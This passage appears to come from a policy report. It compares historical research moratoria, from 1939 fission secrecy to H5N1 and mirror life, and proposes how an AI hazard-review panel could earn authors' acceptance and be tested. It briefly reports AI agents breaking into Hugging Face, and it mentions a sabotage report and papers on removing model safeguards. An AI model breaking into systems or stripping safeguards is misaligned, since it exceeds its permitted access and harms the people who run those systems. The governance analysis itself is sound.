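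Szilard's friends cabled Paris on 31 March with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals wouldn't print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr agreed to take part, though he doubted that anyone could keep the important results from military experts.

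Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris team, replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and then that he would publish. Weart pieced together his reasons, mostly from his colleagues' later recollections:

- He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- He didn't expect everyone to keep the pact. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringe of Columbia were behind it.
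- If others published first, his team might not get the money to develop nuclear power.
- Copies of the manuscripts would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- An American news service had reported, wrongly, that the Washington group had already made the Paris team's main discovery, so the secret seemed to be out.

Weart thought the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Relational theory would predict this, since people give more weight to a request from a colleague they respect. But a letter from Fermi would also have confirmed to Joliot that his main competitor was going to wait. The cable from New York said the American authors had agreed to delay their papers, but when Fermi had written to Joliot in February about his own work on fission, he had not mentioned secrecy.

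The Columbia group then gave up and published. In April the French estimated in *Nature* that each fission released three or four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it persuaded scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

### A committee run by post

When war began in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States mostly carried on. Szilard held back his own paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard had told a government committee that physicists who hadn't yet made a name for themselves deserved compensation for not publishing, perhaps an addition to their salaries.

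Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made carbon suitable for a reactor. He withheld the measurement only after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. Weart thought that publishing the correct value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

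The informal arrangement did not reach everyone. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, the first step towards making plutonium for a bomb. They had failed to see that their work had anything to do with fission, so they weren't defying anyone.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a more systematic review. He wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him fission papers before publication. His committee passed the papers around by post, let harmless ones appear and gave sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered American fission research, without government participation.

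A list from March 1946 is evidence that authors complied. In it, John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, named 18 articles and letters that their authors had voluntarily withheld during the war (APS News, 2024). We can't tell from the list how many physicists avoided the committee, but nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office, so anyone who did would have had trouble publishing.

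This was in effect hazard review, and it dealt with two of Joliot's worries, because authors kept their claim to be first and could expect rivals to wait too. The war also helped it win support. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier, before German troops overran France. An AI panel has no agreed enemy. It also has no journal that everyone needs, since the student who broke the safeguards can post her paper herself.

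### Eleven biologists stop their own experiments

The moratorium on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, began with a telephone call. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, rang Berg to object, and Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a new enzyme had made such work much easier by 1973, and scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg.

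In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine others published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings found in bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA. The halt had no fixed end, but they proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were worried about a possible danger rather than a demonstrated one.

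The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method together and had as much to gain from using it as anyone. Because they accepted the moratorium too, it was difficult to accuse the group of holding back rivals.

Other researchers were less pleased. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum questioning the scope of the halt but promising to stop his own experiments of the first type. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut bacteria, wished the Americans had been less pompous. He was angry partly because *Nature* had left out a word when it printed their letter, which made it look as if they wanted to ban his long-standing research.

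Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium despite widespread consternation. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports the same. So does Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for an AI safety institute, but it relies on Berg, so the three sources aren't independent. Nobody seems to have inspected laboratories. Still, a secret experiment would have done little for a scientist's career, since publishing it would have led people to ask when it was done. Curtiss's promise, made within weeks, is good evidence that at least one critic complied. The claim of universal compliance is therefore plausible but unproven, and it covers only about seven months.

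### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 13 countries attended the promised meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without strict rules. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists whom they might have to compensate if something escaped, and said that officials might take over making the rules. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to reach agreement. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the organisers' final statement. Berg had hoped to avoid formal votes, but the participants had asked for them.

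The vote may overstate how much the scientists agreed. Grace cites a claim by the author Henry Bourne, based on what Cohen and Boyer told him, that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some were afraid to speak or vote as they believed.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Most American researchers then had to follow them to keep their grants, so their later compliance shows much less about whether researchers comply willingly than the moratorium does.

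### Sixty days that lasted a year

By late 2011, two teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread readily between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. The US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

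On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause, during which they would not make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals or experiment with the live ones they already had. They didn't offer to delay the two papers. CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that Fouchier called the pause "a pity" but was worried the government might otherwise stop the research.

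NIH had paid for both studies, and said that it and the other US agencies that funded such research would abide by the pause. An American laboratory that carried on would therefore have risked its grants. This makes the H5N1 pause a weaker example of voluntary restraint than the recombinant-DNA moratorium, although the researchers announced the pause before NIH said it would abide by it.

Michael Osterholm, a member of the board that advised the government on such research, correctly warned that 60 days was too short. The researchers extended the pause while governments reviewed laboratory safety. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that work should resume wherever a government had approved it. Governments were reaching different conclusions about which laboratories were safe enough.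 Fouchier and colleagues reported that advisers to the Dutch government still accepted an enhanced level 3 laboratory, while Canada's public health agency required level 4, the highest.

*Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) announced the end of the pause on 23 January 2013, after 369 days. All 39 original signers signed it, along with one newcomer. They said that researchers in the United States, and those abroad with US money, should still wait for the government's decision. The group had kept to the pause for six times as long as it had promised, though the 60-day limit was probably one reason people had joined. NIH's Anthony Fauci said at the time that researchers didn't want an open-ended moratorium. Because this pause ran so far past its limit, researchers may be slower to believe another 60-day promise.

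Outsiders again had to rely mainly on what the scientists told them. When a Chinese team published a study of 127 hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus, it said it had finished all the experiments before the pause, according to CIDRAP News' *Study: Lab-made H5N1-H1N1 viruses spread in guinea pigs*. There is no particular reason to doubt the team, but it felt the need to say so, which suggests that other researchers would have noticed a breach.

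### He Jiankui's breach

Heritable genome editing means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child could pass on. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the editing tool CRISPR, wrote in *Science* that they strongly discouraged anyone from trying it in patients. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. They said laboratory research on embryos could continue. Neither group set a date for lifting the restriction or formally called it a moratorium.

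In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Chinese investigators concluded that he had forged ethics approval. A third edited child was born later, and a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

Several foreign scientists had known something of He's plans, and some had privately advised him against them, but nobody raised a public alarm. Those who knew had no agreed place to report the plans. Fear of punishment didn't stop him, perhaps because he expected praise.

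Thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR by then, and as far as anyone knows nearly all of them obeyed the restriction. Their compliance is weak evidence that they accepted it, because most had no wish to make a gene-edited baby and no fertility clinic to do it in. The restriction tested only the few people who wanted to be first. Compliance with a hazard panel is similarly weak evidence of acceptance, since most authors have nothing dangerous to hide.

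In 2019, Eric Lander, Doudna's co-inventor Emmanuelle Charpentier and sixteen others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium with a fixed term, perhaps five years. In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. A longer halt gives researchers more time to resolve the safety problems, but more people and, increasingly, companies have to comply with it.

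### Stopping before anyone can start

Many of life's molecules, like gloves, exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create one unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not object to making mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had stopped her own work towards a mirror cell.

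Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The scientists agreed more easily about a complete mirror organism than about the steps towards it. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make drugs more cheaply, but it would also be a step towards a mirror bacterium.

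No laboratory is known to have broken this restriction, but the authors thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to give up an experiment that was ready to run. Adamala's decision is stronger evidence of restraint than the lack of known violations. The warning came before anyone had built a career or a company on making mirror life, which should make the restriction easier to honour.

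### The AI pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including some leading AI researchers, but no major laboratory said it would comply. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company of his own within four months.

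Another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. There have also been real pauses. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But management decided on this pause, and employees stop when their employer tells them to, so it doesn't show what they would give up by choice.

### Which explanations fit?

| Halt | Did the callers give up work of their own? | Stated end | Who could do the work | Result |
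|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Yes, but the French doubted that everyone would | When no harm was likely | A handful of laboratories | Failed |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Yes | None, but authors would get credit later | Few laboratories | Held |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | A meeting within months | A small but growing field | Held, by the callers' account |
| H5N1, 2012 | Yes | 60 days | Few laboratories | Held for a year, as far as is known |
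| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Mostly not | None | Many laboratories | At least one breach |
| Mirror life, 2024 | At least one did | When evidence showed it was safe | Nobody yet | Not yet tested |
| Training large AI systems, 2023 | Mostly not | Six months or more | A few companies | Ignored |

In all three cases where the moratorium held, the people asking for the halt were well placed to do the work and stopped doing it. This seems the most promising explanation, but it is partly circular. Researchers who have just promised in print to stop an experiment are unlikely to run it the next month, and if they make up much of the field, the moratorium has largely succeeded when they sign. It is harder to win over someone like Joliot, who hadn't signed and had a good deal to lose.

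A narrow scope also helped. According to Grace, the Berg committee limited its list of experiments partly so that other scientists would accept it. Researchers could carry on with most of their work, as the flu researchers could in 2012. The AI letter covered only a few projects, but they were the leading companies' most important ones. Compliance may depend less on how many experiments are forbidden than on how much they overlap with what researchers most want to do. A narrow scope can't be enough by itself, since He Jiankui needed to do only one forbidden experiment and did it anyway.

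A promised end date reassured the flu researchers, but the AI letter also offered one and researchers did not honour the pause it called for. The physicists of 1940 honoured their moratorium with no end date, but they had a promise of eventual credit, which may matter as much to a scientist.

A moratorium is more likely to hold when few laboratories have to keep to it. If each laboratory independently has a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% in a field of 10 and 37% in a field of 100. Real laboratories influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration. But where a single breach is enough to cause harm, as when someone posts a working attack, a large field needs almost perfect compliance. Small numbers don't guarantee success, however, as the AI letter failed even though only a few companies needed to agree.

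The companies' inability to see what their rivals were doing might explain that failure better. Each company would have worried that its rivals were training in secret, just as Joliot expected someone else to publish. Breit could largely remove this worry because the papers came through the journals. A biologist who broke a moratorium would eventually have to publish to get any credit, but a company can profit from a secretly trained model without publishing anything.

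Funders strengthened the H5N1 pause, but Breit's committee of physicists managed without them in 1940. The National Academy endorsed the recombinant DNA moratorium in 1974, and NIH made rules only after it had ended. Fear of outside regulation also explains only part of the compliance. Fouchier admitted to it in 2012, and it seems to have affected the vote at Asilomar, but by the time the lawyers spoke there, scientists had already honoured the moratorium for seven months. The physicists in 1940 seem to have been moved by fear of Germany instead, and an official had told Szilard that they could impose whatever censorship they liked on themselves.

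Seven cases can't show how much each reason contributed, particularly as several usually applied at once. Historians also remember the halts that famous scientists called, and there may have been others that everyone ignored.

We can't safely infer from these cases that AI researchers will accept hazard review. A moratorium stops everyone, so nobody falls behind, but a hazard panel that holds the student's paper for ninety days stops only her, and her rivals can publish first. Breit's committee, the closest parallel to such a panel, protected authors' priority for this reason. The biology moratoria also dealt largely with accidents in the scientists' own laboratories, which they could prevent by stopping, whereas the student can tell herself that anyone who misused her paper would be responsible for the harm.

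### When the government stopped the money

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu in its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make the viruses behind influenza, SARS and MERS more dangerous, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It also asked researchers to pause such work voluntarily, whoever funded it.

The funding pause affected about twenty projects. Some scientists had publicly asked for such restrictions. Others complained that officials had defined the work too broadly and included research on vaccines and on mice for studying MERS, which had little to do with making a pandemic virus. NIH later let several projects continue. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a new review for such grants.

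Researchers who lost the money had little choice but to comply, so their compliance is not evidence that they accepted the decision. The complaints about scope resemble Anderson's in 1974, but he was free to ignore the moratorium if he found it absurd, so the Berg committee had a strong reason to keep its list short. Officials who control grants have less reason to limit what they restrict. But a government can stop a researcher who would never have volunteered to stop, at least if he needs its money. A cut in American grants would not have affected He Jiankui.

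### Who was missing at Asilomar

Scientists' acceptance of a moratorium doesn't show that it protects the right people. On the third day at Asilomar, the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. The writers, molecular biologists and bacterial geneticists themselves, argued that their profession couldn't wisely regulate the new technology alone. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference didn't formally discuss the letter.

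Berg chose the participants, nearly all of them experts in the field, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. According to Grace, critics also noted the lack of specialists in public health and the environment. Most of the people deciding when to resume the research wanted to do it themselves. Scientists could also misjudge their own work in good faith. Pollack thought he would probably have explained his concerns away if the experiment had been his own.

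Berg replied that weapons and human engineering were still far off, while laboratories urgently needed to know which experiments were safe. He also thought the conference had won the public's trust, because scientists had raised the alarm themselves and more than a tenth of those present were journalists. But the journalists could not publish until the conference ended, and could only report what the scientists had decided. Laboratory technicians and neighbours, who might have been the first to fall ill, had no vote.

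Berg was probably right that openness helped, since Congress never passed a law restricting the research. But Fredrickson described years of angry dispute after the conference. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), on the day NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating on television whether to ban the work at Harvard and MIT.

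The fears turned out to be largely unfounded. Berg wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. But this doesn't answer Science for the People's criticism, because nobody at Asilomar could have known how the experiments would turn out. Giving outsiders a say also didn't lead to a permanent ban. Cambridge halted some of the research for several months and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The board heard from both sides and recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra precautions.

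## Which features should an AI hazard review have, and how could they be tested?

A hazard panel holds back one author's paper while her rivals carry on, so it can't rely on the shared sacrifice that helped some moratoria last. It has to earn acceptance case by case. Eight features might help: a written scope, early contact with authors, a hearing before the decision, reasons for it, deadlines, precedents, an appeal to someone not involved in the original decision, and a published count of decisions. Any of these can become a formality. The evidence is strongest for the hearing and the reasons. Support for the others comes mostly from surveys, the practice of a few institutions, or argument.

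### Before the panel decides

With a written scope, authors can tell which papers need review, ideally before they start the work. They can also resist mission creep more easily by pointing out that the wording doesn't cover their paper. People seem to follow workplace rules better when the rules are written down, though most of those rules cover things that are easier to define than danger.

Two recent US policies on biological research set their scope differently. The government's 2024 policy on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that people could misuse, largely covered specified types of experiment on specified organisms and toxins. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced it in July 2026 with what it calls a risk-based approach. It bars federal funding for any work on a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk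 of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and could seriously harm society. Scientists have to judge for themselves whether their work meets this description, and those who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

An AI panel could define its scope with a general test, a dozen examples of research that is covered and a dozen of research that isn't. Revising the examples twice a year would keep them from becoming outdated, and the examples would make the test less vague. This would take the panel a few days. Adding "any other research of concern" to the scope would make it meaningless, because it would then cover everything.

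Early contact lets the panel influence a project while the author can still change it easily. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that advice often comes too late in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They searched the public reviews of 47,893 submissions to the AI conference ICLR and found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics. They then compared the earlier and later versions of 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and had later reappeared. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 76 papers (17%) had new methods or procedures, such as an added safety test or tighter control over who could get the data.

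A flag is one reviewer's opinion and may be wrong, so these authors weren't necessarily evading anything. In most of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. The study couldn't count authors who dropped a project because of a flag, but it suggests that a comment on a finished paper seldom changes the research.

Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require a short ethics submission before the full paper. For hazard review, this would take up reviewers' time on many projects that never lead to a full paper, and it would miss anything discovered after the submission, as happened with the student who broke the safeguards. Authors may not welcome it, since American scientists gave a low rating to advice during planning. A voluntary consultation therefore seems a better start. For it to be worth much, an author who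 follows the panel's advice should be able to rely on it later unless the facts have changed.

The case for a hearing before the decision rests on the voice experiment, but the undergraduates who took part had little at stake, so the size of the effect on authors is uncertain. A panel could send the author a draft decision and give her ten days to answer in writing or on a call. If the panel contests 60 papers a year and three members join a half-hour call about each one, the calls will take 90 hours of their combined time.

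Authors who argue repeatedly at hearings and see nothing change may grow more resentful, which is the frustration effect that Folger described. A panel should therefore invite only arguments that could still affect its decision. Authors may also break their promises. Nishi and colleagues found that some authors conceded points while reviewers could still raise scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. The panel should write down what an author agrees to and check later whether she did it.

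### Reasons, deadlines and precedents

Giving reasons takes little effort, and the pooled studies of explanations and Greenberg's pay-cut experiment both suggest that it works. Experiments on public decisions suggest that an authority may not need to open its meetings. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that officials who decide behind closed doors can gain a good deal of legitimacy by carefully explaining the decision afterwards. Letting people watch increased legitimacy further only when the discussion was close to an ideal of respectful, rational argument. *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, the journal version, reports tests of this using invented cases of decisions in schools, and describes the effects of transparency reforms as rather unpredictable.

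They measured whether people accepted the procedure, and accepting a procedure is easier than giving up part of a paper. The result is still convenient for a hazard panel, which can't hold its discussions in public. But secrecy may still do harm. A randomised survey experiment in Germany, *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, found that secretive negotiations reduced public support for the resulting policy.

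Writing reasons down may also improve the decision. In *Over regulating can put subjects at risk*, Keith-Spiegel argued that board members can sometimes notice their own bias when they try to justify a refusal on paper. She also described a board that announced rejections on a form letter with an X in a box marked "Disapproved".

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a better form for anyone who wants to restrict AI safety research. A committee has to fill in and sign five parts:

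1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible this is and how much harm it would do
3. whether cutting details or limiting access would be enough
4. how much the committee will release, and to whom
5. a date or condition for looking at the restriction again

Any missing part is a reason not to approve the restriction. This puts the burden of justification on the committee, and authors should like that, but nobody seems to have tried it. Navaie also gives the lead researcher a seat on the committee, which may have only three members. This goes well beyond a hearing, because the researcher would help decide her own case.

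Reviewers can fill even a five-part form with stock phrases. One simple check is to remove the paper's title from the letter and see whether the letter would fit another paper equally well. If it would, the author has learned very little from it.

A deadline protects authors from losing a year to indecision. Researchers in two surveys wanted speed above all, though that doesn't show that deadlines make authors more honest. The new US policy gives its national review body 90 days to make a recommendation, but only "to the extent practicable", and 30 days in urgent cases. A 90-day wait could make a student miss a conference.

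The review also needs a rule for what happens when the panel misses its deadline. If the paper were automatically released on day 91, an overloaded panel would let dangerous work out by accident, and this couldn't be undone. It would be safer to send late cases straight to the panel's chair, who would have to explain the delay to the author within a week. A rushed panel may also hold whatever it doesn't understand, or pause the deadline by asking a trivial question. Publishing the longest waits as well as the average would make both problems easier to spot.

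Precedents help authors predict decisions and help the panel treat similar papers alike. The evidence for this is limited to a few boards that keep records of past cases, and it doesn't measure whether their decisions became more consistent. Precedents also carry an unusual risk for a hazard panel, because a detailed collection of its cases would be a guide to dangerous methods. Under the 2024 US policy, institutions had to publish their review procedures but could keep individual cases private. A panel could publish short, disguised summaries and date each one, because a ruling on a weak model may be a poor guide to a stronger one. The summaries would be of little use if the panel published only easy cases, or cited old ones without checking whether the danger had changed.

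### An appeal to someone new

If an ethics committee in Britain rejects a study, the researcher can ask for a different committee to review it. According to the Health Research Authority's *Feedback or concerns*, she has to explain in writing why she is appealing. If the authority accepts the appeal, the second committee reads the original documents and her letter. Under the University of Oxford's *Central University Research Ethics Committee* appeal procedure, a panel considers the proposal afresh, reaches its own decision and gives written reasons within five days.

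Appeals are often weaker in dual-use biology review, the closest existing equivalent of AI hazard review. The 2024 US policy required institutions to let scientists appeal when a committee classed their research as dual-use, but didn't specify who should hear the appeal. Under the University of Texas at Arlington's *Appeal Process*, the vice president for research may consult outside experts and ask the original committee to reconsider, but its second decision is final. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Dual Use Research of Concern* page, the committee there also deliberates on appeals against its own classifications. Under Mississippi State University's (2023) procedure, which covers biosafety, the chair at least invites the scientist to the meeting.

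COGR, an association of American research institutions, asked in a presentation whether the federal agency would make the final decision on classification anyway. The 2026 policy doesn't require an appeal, so although institutions may still offer one, a scientist who has lost a grant can't count on it. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), which also reported specialists' fears that it would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

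The permitted grounds for appeal can matter as much as who hears the case. The University of Westminster's *Research Ethics Appeals Procedure* (2024) allows an appeal only if the committee seriously departed from its procedures. Such a rule wouldn't help the student if a hazard panel followed its procedures but overlooked an older paper that contained her settings. The University of Bath's *Research ethics committee review appeals procedure* is more generous and lets researchers challenge changes that are disproportionate or would undermine the study.

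Some appeals are also hard to start. Wrexham University's *University Research Ethics Appeal Procedure* asks for a letter of support from a dean or associate dean, which a junior researcher with an unpopular project might not get. Lancaster University's *Research Ethics Review Appeals Procedure*, revised in April 2026, applies the university's victimisation and harassment policies to protect people who appeal. Such protection would matter in AI too, where a student who appeals may later want a job from someone on the panel.

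AI researchers already have a right of appeal in one related area. In May 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. A moderator has to flag the paper and a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the author can then appeal (ETV Bharat, 2026).

The case for appeals rests mostly on argument. Correctability is one of Leventhal's six rules, but there seem to be no data on how often these appeals succeed or how people who lose them feel. A completely fresh review may reward luck if panels are inconsistent. In the earlier example of two panels with a kappa of 0.25, 60% of the authors who appealed from one to the other would win. The appeal panel should see the first panel's reasons and name the fact or judgement it rejects. Navaie proposes a compromise in which at least half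 the members of the second committee must be new.

Appeals by authors also correct only one kind of mistake, which is holding a harmless paper. When the panel approves a dangerous paper, the people it could harm, such as a small-business owner who could lose his files, can't appeal because they will never hear of it. Over the years this could unintentionally make a panel more lenient. The panel could give an independent safety reviewer the same right to appeal, within a week and before the paper appears.

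### A published count of decisions

Yearly figures let outsiders see how often the panel restricts papers and how long its reviews take. The new US policy requires its review body to report publicly each year on its recommendations and to name its members. Navaie would go further and publish an entry for every restriction, listing the type of material withheld, when the restriction will be reviewed and who signed it. Both measures are meant to provide accountability, but neither has been shown to make researchers more willing to comply.

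A public entry for each paper could be risky. A criminal who read "Method for removing safeguards, withheld in March" would learn that such a method exists and, in a small field, might guess whose computer to break into. Yearly totals are safer, but they can obscure important differences if they put a corrected sentence and a suppressed paper in the same category. It would be more useful to count separately the papers that the panel published unchanged, changed, delayed, limited and withheld, and the decisions it reversed after a hearing or an appeal.

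### When the reason is itself dangerous

Suppose a software company tells the panel in confidence that a criminal group could corrupt a widely used model if it had a cheap way to remove the safeguards, so the panel wants the student to cut the settings from her paper. If the panel tells her why and she mentions it to a friend, the group may learn which paper to look for, and the company may stop sharing what it knows. If the panel tells her nothing, she has only its word that the danger is real. There are four main ways to handle this.

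The panel could check the student's background, have her sign a confidentiality agreement, and then show her everything. She could then dispute the facts, perhaps by pointing out that the group could already use a method from last year. This option gives her the best chance of correcting a mistake. But the checks might take longer than the delay she is complaining about, and a student from abroad might fail them because of her nationality. The agreement might also prevent her from saying in public that the reasons were poor.

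A summary is much quicker. The panel could tell the researcher that her exact settings would help a known type of attacker, that the rest of the paper is fine, and that it will look again in six months. De Fine Licht and colleagues' results are encouraging, but they may not extend to a summary that leaves out the decisive fact, because it requires her to trust the panel more than an ordinary explanation would. At a minimum, the summary should tell her what to change.

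Alternatively, somebody the student trusts could read the file for her. The panel would keep a list of perhaps ten respected researchers who had already agreed to confidentiality, and she would choose one. This reader would tell her only whether the reasons supported the decision and whether the panel could safely reveal more. METR did something similar when it judged the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report. The arrangement fails if the reader depends on the panel's goodwill for future work. The reader also can't easily ask the student about the secret facts, so he may miss an objection that only she could have made.

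Finally, the panel could write down its full reasons on the day it decides, leave a sealed copy with an outsider, and publish them when the danger has passed. This doesn't help the student now, but it stops the panel from thinking up a better reason afterwards. The promised date for disclosure may slip, as the end of the 60-day bird flu pause did, so the restriction should lapse on that date unless the panel renews it with fresh reasons.

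No experiment has compared these four options by testing them on researchers whose own papers were under review. The most workable arrangement is probably to give every author a summary, provide a trusted reader for anyone who asks, and keep a sealed record in all cases. Full clearance would be worth the trouble only when the author is likely to know something that the panel can't find out any other way.

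Secret reasons should also be rare, since the student already understands her own method and the panel can discuss most of the danger with her openly. The panel should count how many of its decisions rely on secret reasons. If the count rises from 6 of 60 decisions one year to 40 of 60 the next, the threat may have changed, or the panel may be using secrecy because it is convenient.

### What to measure

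A panel that wants to know whether these features work needs several measures, because each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness among authors whose papers the panel held | An outsider asks them a month after the decision, perhaps with items from the IRB-RAT | The angriest may not answer |
| Voluntary early submissions | Count authors who ask for advice before they have to | Authors may only want a certificate for a funder |
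| Completeness of disclosure | Rerun a sample of the code and compare its cost and effect with the form | It can't reveal a method that isn't in the code |
| Agreement on duplicate cases | Send some papers to two sets of reviewers who don't know about each other | Both sets may share a bias |
| Missed hazards | Have experts review a random sample of the papers that passed | The experts can also be wrong |

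The number of complaints doesn't belong in this table because it can fall even if the review hasn't improved. Suppose a panel holds 60 papers one year and gets 15 complaints, then holds 20 the next year and gets 3. Complaints fell by 80%, but the panel also held far fewer papers. If the danger hadn't changed, the panel may just have become more lenient. Or authors may have learned to leave out whatever would have got their papers held, leaving them nothing to complain about.

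Checking a sample of passed papers helps to detect leniency. The US policy allows a similar check, since the review body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists declare that their research isn't dangerous. Suppose an AI panel passes 240 papers and experts check 60 of them. If they find 3 dangerous ones, the panel has probably missed about 12 in all. Finding none would be reassuring but not conclusive, because there would still be about a 5% chance of that result if the panel had missed ten.

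To detect evasion, somebody has to check what authors do after the panel no longer has power over them. Nishi and colleagues did this by searching a large index of publications for similar titles, names and abstracts, then reading each likely match. A panel could search papers and public code a year after each decision for the material it had asked authors to remove. It should ask the author before drawing conclusions, because a rival may have published the same thing in the meantime.

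### A trial with 300 contested papers

The most convincing test would be a randomised trial. Suppose 60% of authors now accept a panel's decision when it contests their paper, and the panel hopes to raise this to 75% by giving better written reasons. Authors could count as accepting a decision if they agree that the panel was entitled to make it and say they would follow it even if nobody would notice a breach.

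The trial needs enough papers to distinguish a real improvement from luck. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (a two-sided test), and want an 80% chance, called power, of detecting the difference if it exists. These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the usual formula for the papers needed in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

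So the trial needs about 150 contested papers in each group, or 300 in total. A laboratory that reviews 300 papers a year and contests 20% of them would have 60 contested papers a year, so it would need five years to finish the trial. By then its models, reviewers and reputation would all have changed. Five similar laboratories could finish in one year if they pooled their cases.

The trial may need more papers than that. If better reasons raised acceptance only to 67.5%, each group would need about 640 papers. If 80% of authors answer, the laboratories need about 375 contested papers to get 300 answers. Even if the trial found the hoped-for 15-point increase, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points.

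The panel would decide each case first, and a computer would then assign the author an ordinary or a detailed letter. That way the two groups would receive the same mix of decisions. Reviewers may find it hard to go back to writing short letters once they are used to writing detailed ones, so different staff should write each kind.

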